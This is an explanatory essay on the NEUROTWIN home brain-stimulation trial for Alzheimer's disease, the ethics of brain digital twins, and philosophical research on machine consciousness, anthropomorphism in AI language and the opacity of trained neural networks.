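ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Digital Twins for Model-driven Non-invasive Electrical Brain Stimulation (NEUROTWIN)* describes a pilot trial run by the Santa Lucia hospital in Rome. It planned for 30 patients aged 50 to 85 with mild to moderate disease. Each patient was to have 40 one-hour sessions of stimulation at home, five days a week for eight weeks, and 40 sham sessions, in which the device delivered current only briefly at the start and end. The real and sham periods were two months apart and came in random order, and neither patients nor staff were to know which was which. The main aim was to test feasibility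 and safety.

This crossover design suits a small trial because each patient is compared with themselves. It is less suited to a disease that keeps getting worse, or to a treatment whose effects might outlast the two-month break.

The trial's models were much less like twins than the project's name suggests. The researchers chose the electrode positions with a computer search over head models from a group of Alzheimer's patients. Those models represent how tissue conducts electricity and do not simulate brain activity. All patients were to receive the same frequency. Only the strength of the current depended on the individual, and the researchers used a formula to calculate it from three measurements around the head, all of which could be taken with a tape measure.

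Lucia Mencarelli and colleagues posted a preprint on the trial in 2025. In his comments to CORDIS, Ruffini emphasises an effect on gamma activity and a workable procedure for treating frail patients at home, but mentions no improvement in memory or daily life. A separate home trial, *Home-Based Gamma Transcranial Alternating Current Stimulation in Patients With Alzheimer Disease*, did find such improvements after stimulating a different brain region, so the treatment itself may well help. But Neurotwin compared its stimulation with a sham, which can't show whether a personalised brain model adds anything. Researchers would need to compare model-designed stimulation with a standard dose to find that out.

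### What is at stake for patients

Salles set out the ethical issues in a talk to brain and computing researchers in September 2022. In her slides, *Brain Models and Digital Twins*, she first asks what a digital twin is, because the answer affects what patients must agree to. One could regard it as a representation that stands in for the brain, as one that also predicts and prescribes, or even as an extension of the patient's body. If the twin is a kind of medical record, patients need to consent to how others use their data. If it is part of the body, experiments on it might require consent too.

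Calling the model a twin can make consent harder in Neurotwin. Suppose a doctor tells a patient with Alzheimer's disease that a digital twin of her brain will guide the treatment. She could reasonably conclude that someone has simulated her brain and tested the current on the simulation. In the Rome trial, that would have been false. To be accurate, the doctor would have had to say that researchers had chosen the electrode positions for people with her disease and adjusted the current to the size of her head.

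A true digital twin would also make consent more difficult, because it would go on collecting data. The position paper warns that combining scans, genetic data and clinical records can identify a person, that this risk may grow over time, and that patients need to know this when they consent. Someone with Alzheimer's disease may understand the risk when she signs but be unable to reconsider it three years later. Researchers would therefore need to agree with her in advance who can withdraw her data and when to ask for consent again.

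Salles asks how anyone can ensure that a brain model is accurate. A close fit doesn't guarantee accuracy, and a model may be right about some features of a patient and wrong about others. Jiang, Petrella and Hao have proposed a way to identify which parameters of an Alzheimer's model can be trusted. Nguyen (2025) presents this in *Identifiability-Guided Assessment of Digital Twins in Alzheimer's Disease Clinical Research and Care* as a question of trust at the level of the individual. Doctors could use such a method to tell patients which predictions to take seriously.

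Salles also stresses that developers' goals, values and institutional interests influence choices that users never see. Ruffini says that Neurotwin's goal is to compare each patient's brain activity with a "normative (healthy) model" and nudge it towards that state. Somebody has to decide whose brains count as healthy. An 80-year-old's brain activity might look abnormal next to a 50-year-old's but be ordinary for her age. Ruffini's company also has a commercial interest, since it made the device used in the trial. Patients should be able to learn about this interest and whose brains were counted as healthy, though Salles leaves open how much developers must disclose.

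Brain models also raise questions of justice. Salles asks whether they could increase inequality or repeat errors that lead to discrimination. According to the position paper, the large public collections of brain data come mostly from Western countries, so a "healthy" standard based on them may fit other people badly. The Rome trial admitted only patients who had a caregiver and wireless internet where the sessions would take place. These requirements are reasonable for home treatment under remote supervision, but they exclude many people who live alone, even though home treatment might help those who struggle to travel.

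Salles's questions about responsibility concern doctors as much as patients. If a doctor accepts a model's diagnosis and it is wrong, it is unclear who is responsible. Doctors may hesitate to contradict a model that appears more objective than they are. A hospital could reduce this problem by having doctors record their own judgement before they see the model's output. Models that detect ever smaller abnormalities could also lead to overdiagnosis.

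Predictions can also put pressure on people to make major life decisions. EBRAINS lists earlier diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease as a possible use of virtual brain twins. A person whose model predicts decline might give up work or sell a house, even if the prediction has proved reliable only for groups. But an accurate warning gives people time to plan. Salles asks whether models will empower or disempower patients, and the answer probably depends on whether patients can refuse to hear the prediction.

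The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, whom Salles quotes, warns that ethicists may be discussing digital twins far too early, when the discussion is most likely to drift into science fiction. This is a good objection to long debates about the rights of full replicas. It is a weaker objection to discussing consent, because patients in Rome have already received treatment under the name "digital twin".

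Matthias Braun, an ethicist at Erlangen, treats representation as the central problem in *Ethics of digital twins*, a reply to Mittelstadt, Lupton and other commentators. He asks how people should relate to "their" simulations and what control they need. Evers and Salles, by contrast, mostly ask whether a model represents the brain accurately. But a simulation can also represent a person as a lawyer does, by standing in for them when others make decisions. A perfectly accurate model could still do that badly, for instance if doctors consulted it instead of asking the patient what she wanted.

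Guerrero and Evers have worked on these questions within Neurotwin. Guerrero spoke about digital twins in Alzheimer's research at a Paris workshop in May 2022, according to the programme in Tournoud's *Virtual Brains & Digital Twins* (2022). In September 2025, after the project had ended, the two gave a seminar in Uppsala on its ethical implications, *What does it take to responsibly build a realistic brain model?* The project had delivered its required ethics documents by June 2021, within six months of starting. But Evers's only paper in the CORDIS list of Neurotwin's publications is about artificial consciousness. No title on the list concerns consent or the other issues for patients, and Salles's slides offer more guidance to a hospital that wants to use a brain model.

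## Whether a simulated brain could have a mind, and what follows for brain-inspired AI

Evers has been interested in artificial consciousness since at least 2014, when she and Dudai published an article asking whether someone who simulated a brain would also have created a conscious one, meaning one with subjective experiences such as pain. According to Uppsala University's summary, they answered that a computer could never be conscious if consciousness comes from the way biological matter such as living cells is organised or functions, but that it could be if organisation alone is enough, whatever the material.

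### Biological matter or organisation

The argument that organisation alone is enough for a mind rests on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and its effects on other states and behaviour. If that view is right, different materials could support the same state. Suppose surgeons replaced a patient's nerve cells one at a time with artificial parts that responded to every signal exactly as the originals did. She would talk and act as before, and would say that nothing had changed. It would be strange if her experience had faded without her being able to say so. If her experience survived the last replacement, then experience does not require biological matter, and a faithful enough simulation of the same interactions would think and feel too.

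The argument assumes that artificial parts could do everything a nerve cell does. Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024), in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, cite the philosopher Rosa Cao, who argues that this condition is hard to meet. Many materials can perform a function that splits into simple, independent parts, but a complex, integrated function limits which materials will work, down to their fine details. If a nerve cell's job includes reacting to many chemicals in the right way at the right time, perhaps only something very like a nerve cell can do it.

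Chemistry also provides the best evidence that biology matters. Farisco and his co-authors point out that sleep, waking and the altered states that drugs cause all depend on proteins in the brain, whereas computers "have no pharmacology". This shows that chemistry changes consciousness in brains, but not that consciousness requires chemistry. A drug might matter only because it changes how cells signal to one another, which a simulation could include. Farisco and his co-authors accept that the features they associate with human consciousness may not be necessary for consciousness in a machine.

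Dudai and Evers's conditional also leaves out an intermediate position. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the information that a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate. On this theory, the machine's physical structure matters but need not be biological, so a neuromorphic computer, whose physical components resemble nerve cells, could be conscious, while a digital simulation of a brain could not, however accurate it was. "Organisation" can therefore mean the organisation of a program or of the machine running it, and what the conditional implies depends on which one matters.

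### Simulating a process and having it

Functionalists think consciousness is a pattern that a program can reproduce, just as a simulated pocket calculator really does calculate. Their opponents think it is more like a storm, which a computer can simulate without producing any rain. These comparisons clarify the disagreement but don't settle it.

The Virtual Epileptic Patient (VEP) is not evidence for either side of the debate over whether a simulated brain could have a mind. When a computer simulates a seizure, no tissue discharges, so no seizure occurs. The model also reproduces very little of what a functionalist would count as a mind, since its equations include no perceptions, memories or goals. Even if the VEP correctly predicted the outcome of every operation, a functionalist and someone who thinks minds require biology could both accept the result without changing their views. A hospital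 can therefore use the model without first solving the problem of consciousness, which is part of what Evers and Salles meant when they suggested that limited fidelity might be a virtue.

### Signs of consciousness in animals and machines

For a far more detailed simulation, or an advanced robot, someone would need a way to tell whether it was conscious. Pennartz, Farisco and Evers (2019), in *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, begin with what consciousness does for an animal. They think it combines the senses into a single survey of the animal's body and surroundings, which the animal uses to make complex decisions. From this they derive six indicators:

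- goal-directed behaviour, and learning that relies on a model of the world
- a brain whose anatomy and physiology suit it to combining the senses
- performance on tests of perception, including signs that the animal can judge its own perceptions
- memory of particular events, with their place and time
- susceptibility to illusions, and to images that can be seen in two ways
- spatial behaviour that treats objects as staying put while the animal moves

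A monkey called Helen illustrates the last of these. Surgeons had removed nearly all of her primary visual cortex, yet she could cross a room full of obstacles and catch passing flies. But she repeatedly tried to pick up a piece of black tape stuck to the floor, as if she had just discovered it each time. She could react to what she saw but apparently had no stable picture of where things were.

None of the indicators proves consciousness, so Pennartz and colleagues look for agreement among them, much as doctors grade a coma by adding up scores on several tests. Rodents and birds do well on all six indicators, although the evidence for some of them is still thin. A later article on patients who cannot respond, *Indicators and criteria of consciousness*, explains that "indicator" is a better word than "criterion" because "criterion" may suggest a clear threshold.

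The three authors judged that the deep networks and robots of 2019 were not conscious. Typical image-recognition networks passed information only from input to output and had no internal model of their situation. They also made gross mistakes about what was happening in a picture. Much of this evidence is now out of date, since current AI models can discuss pictures in detail and carry out long tasks on their own.

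Two of their other objections have held up better over time. The first is that designers can program a robot to show the right behaviour. The second is that a machine with processors thousands of times faster than nerve cells might solve a problem by checking the things around it one by one, without forming an overall survey. The authors therefore want researchers to observe machines for long periods in changing circumstances, as biologists observe animals, rather than rely on a short conversation. Their model is a group of orcas that make waves together to wash a seal off the ice, adjusting to one another and to the prey.

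Long observation is better at ruling out pre-programmed behaviour than at ruling out a fast, non-conscious method, which could still let a robot improvise for months. Pennartz and his co-authors criticise integrated information theory because nobody could check its implication that, say, a cyclone is slightly conscious. Their own approach has a milder form of the same problem with machines, because a robot could pass every test and there would still be room to doubt that it was conscious. *Will We Ever Have Conscious Machines?* argues more generally that even if a system had the same computations and behaviour as a living one, its consciousness would still be open to question. Farisco has since written on the Uppsala centre's blog that the indicators were developed for humans and animals, and that researchers are still working out how to adapt them to AI.

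### What brains have that current AI lacks

In their 2024 paper, Farisco, Evers and Changeux start from brain features they consider important for consciousness and compare AI with them. They contrast this with the approach of Patrick Butlin and others, who draw up a list of requirements from scientific theories of consciousness and check AI systems against it. Farisco and his colleagues rule out an artificial replica of human consciousness for now, but not a quite different artificial kind. They admit that AI already has partial versions of many of the brain features they list.

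| Feature of brains | What they think current AI lacks | Partial versions they mention |
|---|---|---|
| Varied chemistry and cell types | Hardware uses few chemical elements, and artificial neurons are simple functions | Neuromorphic chips that copy small circuits of the cortex |
| Spontaneous activity | AI mostly responds to inputs, and its internal activity is mostly noise | Networks that need spontaneous activity in order to learn |
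| A body and emotions | AI has no apparent emotional stake in what happens | Robots, and a network designed to regulate its own internal state |
| Long development | AI has nothing like the 25 or so years in which experience and culture shape a human brain | Systems that learn from feedback on their actions |
| Social life | AI lacks human social relationships and ethical responsibility | AI agents that share information and learn from one another |

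They also argue that consciousness may have evolved to cope with the brain's limited speed and capacity. A signal from the senses takes about 300 milliseconds to become conscious, and a brain can handle only a little complex information at once. A computer with far more memory and processing power might do the same tasks without consciousness. This argument explains well how a machine could match human performance without experiencing anything, but it is weaker as evidence that machines experience nothing, because consciousness could arise in a machine for some other reason.

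Some computer scientists are much more confident about machine consciousness. Lenore and Manuel Blum called a 2024 paper *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*. A functionalist could object that the Uppsala list mixes what a mind needs with how human brains happened to acquire it. Twenty-five years of development matter because of what they leave behind in the adult brain, so an exact copy of that brain would have the results without the history. The same argument applies to evolution. It works less well for emotion, which a functionalist has reason to take seriously because being drawn to some things and avoiding others is itself a function, and an important one in every mind we know of.

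The paper is also less dismissive of current AI than the table suggests. It describes four stages of consciousness, and its authors think AI may reach the lowest, "minimal consciousness", which they attribute to rats and mice. Elsewhere they write that AI currently appears unable to have subjective experience. These claims are compatible if minimal consciousness is only a set of abilities, such as storing representations and using them to guide behaviour. But the paper also applies the term to a human fetus that its authors think would perceive pain, which is an experience. This ambiguity supports their recommendation not to use the word "consciousness" for both humans and machines for the time being.

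### Consciousness as a set of dimensions

In *Preliminaries to artificial consciousness* (2024), Evers, Farisco and colleagues try to make the question more manageable by dividing consciousness into dimensions, such as the richness of the senses, the unity of experience and the sense of self. Each kind of being then has a profile across these dimensions instead of a place on a single scale. An animal or machine might be far behind humans on one dimension and ahead on another, or have one that humans lack, such as echolocation.

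They also warn against what they call the analytical fallacy, which is to treat a theory's definition as evidence. For example, a researcher might accept a theory that equates consciousness with integrated information, measure a lot of it in a computer, and conclude that the computer is conscious. The measurement may be sound, but the conclusion depends on the theory, which nobody has confirmed independently.

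Evers and colleagues take awareness as their test case and set two minimum conditions for it: a system must select relevant information and use it intentionally to reach its goals. They apply these conditions to a robot whose controller switches between two ways of choosing an action. One models the long-term effects of each action, which is flexible but takes a lot of computing. The other relies on learned responses and is quicker but more rigid. They think this design may include some elements of awareness. They don't call the robot intentional, because nothing indicates that it acts from a drive of its own, and they add that its designers defined its rewards. That last point can't be decisive, since evolution gave humans many of their rewards.

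The authors concede that their approach may not settle whether an AI system has experiences, but they suggest that a system scoring above zero on any dimension has some degree of consciousness. That depends heavily on what counts as a dimension. They list reasoning and learning as candidates but leave open whether these belong to consciousness or only to cognition. If reasoning counted, a chess program would have some degree of consciousness. To use the rule, someone would first have to separate conscious reasoning from unconscious reasoning, which is the original problem.

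Profiles are probably more useful to engineers, who can build and test a robot that selects information well without knowing whether it feels anything. The European project CAVAA, which funded the paper, aims to use awareness to improve human-machine interaction, according to Uppsala University's *Brain, consciousness & artificial intelligence*.

### Human words for machines

In *Anthropomorphism in AI* (2020), Salles, Evers and Farisco examine the habit of describing AI as if it had human traits. Earlier writers had mostly discussed the public's attitudes, especially towards social robots, but they are also concerned with the language of AI research. The Ethics Blog reports that they see an "anthropomorphic hype" around neural networks. The name suggests brain tissue, although an artificial neuron is a mathematical function far simpler than a biological neuron.

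Evers and Salles made the same complaint about digital twins a year later. An engineering survey had called a digital twin "a living, intelligent and evolving model" that is always aware of what is happening in the physical world. Evers and Salles replied that a digital model is neither alive nor sentient, so it cannot properly be aware of anything. They acknowledged that the engineers might only have meant to stress how responsive such a model is.

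Evers and Salles are surely right to reject "living" as a description of digital twins. It is harder for them to reject "aware" after the 2024 paper, in which Evers and her co-authors credit a robot with possible elements of awareness because it selects information that serves its goals. A digital twin that monitors an aircraft and picks out signs of damage does something similar. The engineers' mistake was not saying which sense of "aware" they meant, since a patient who hears that a digital twin is "aware" of her brain will probably think of the ordinary sense.

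### A method for analysing brain-inspired AI

Calling an AI system "brain-inspired" may have a similar effect, since people tend to regard the brain as a model of efficiency. In *A method for the ethical analysis of brain-inspired AI* (2024), Farisco, Baldassarre and colleagues, including Salles, want developers to specify what they have borrowed from the brain. A system might, for instance, copy only how connections between cells change with the timing of their signals.

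The analysis then has a practical part and a fundamental part. The practical part covers benefits and risks at four levels. One example is continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use, which brains have and AI researchers are trying to reproduce. A hospital robot with this ability would keep adapting to its ward.

| Level | What it covers | Possible benefit of continual learning | Possible risk |
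|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | How the AI works | It adapts to new situations and fails less often | Its parameters keep changing, so people understand it less |
| Instrumental | How people use it | They can use it in more places | They have less control over it |
| Relational | How people see it and themselves | They regard it as reliable | They feel less capable than the machine |
| Societal | Its social and economic effects | More sectors benefit from AI | It replaces people, even in creative work |

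The fundamental part starts with the developers' goals. If they want the robot to be more autonomous, they should ask how that would affect the autonomy of nurses and patients, and in what sense more autonomy is an improvement. They should then examine their concepts, especially the assumption that the brain is the right model. Some of the brain's features may be workarounds for the limits of living tissue. For example, nerve cells communicate in brief electrical pulses, but copper wire carries signals better than cell membranes do, so a computer may not need pulses.

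The authors conclude that brain-inspired AI raises some new ethical issues and makes some old ones worse. The evidence for new practical issues is rather weak. Every risk in the table could arise with any AI that learns continually, whether or not its designers had studied a brain. The questions about goals and concepts are more distinctive, because only someone who copies the brain has to justify doing so. The method also includes no rule for ranking the risks identified, so a hospital would still have to decide whether fewer failures justify less control.

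### Whether makers understand what they make

The worry about opacity also appears in the 2021 article, where Evers and Salles place AI on their grid of complexity and transparency. Their example of a complex and opaque artefact is an AI built by another very sophisticated AI, which could be almost or entirely beyond human comprehension. They think humans probably could not have built a simple but opaque artefact, "since then it would be well understood", so it would have to come from an AI that had invented some fundamentally new structure.

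This reasoning stretches Vico's maxim about makers, since it treats building a thing as enough for understanding it.

Trained neural networks are a counterexample. People choose the data and write the training procedure, but the procedure sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Suppose engineers train a tiny network to output 1 if exactly one of two switches is on, and 0 otherwise. The inputs $x$ and $y$ are 1 for on and 0 for off, and $\max(0, z)$ means $z$ if it is positive and 0 if it isn't. Training could produce either of these networks:

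$$A = \max(0,\, x+y) - 2\max(0,\, x+y-1)$$

$$B = \max(0,\, x-y) + \max(0,\, y-x)$$

Both networks are right for all four settings of the switches. Network A adds the inputs and corrects the total if it exceeds 1, while network B measures the difference between the inputs. If a faulty switch sends a 2 while the other is off, A outputs 0 and B outputs 2. The engineers know the data, the training procedure and the test results, but they can't say which output they will get until they look at the weights.

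A network this small is easy to inspect. People can understand simple artefacts because they can inspect them, whoever made them. Large language models have billions of weights, and reading them one by one explains almost nothing. In their paper on method, Farisco and colleagues themselves describe neural networks as "complex, opaque, and often not open to scrutiny". An artefact can therefore be opaque even if no AI built it. Evers and Salles could reply that humans did not construct these networks directly, since the training procedure set the weights. That would keep the maxim true as worded, but it would then no longer cover some of the most important things engineers make.

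A weaker version of the maxim is more plausible. In the paper on artificial consciousness, Farisco and colleagues cite the poet Paul Valéry's version, that we understand only what we can build, and suggest that building models of consciousness might help explain the biological kind. Building does help in that researchers can record every value in an artificial network, change a single connection and repeat the experiment exactly, which nobody can do with a living brain. A detailed brain simulation would offer the same advantage, even if its makers at first understood it no better than they understand the brain.
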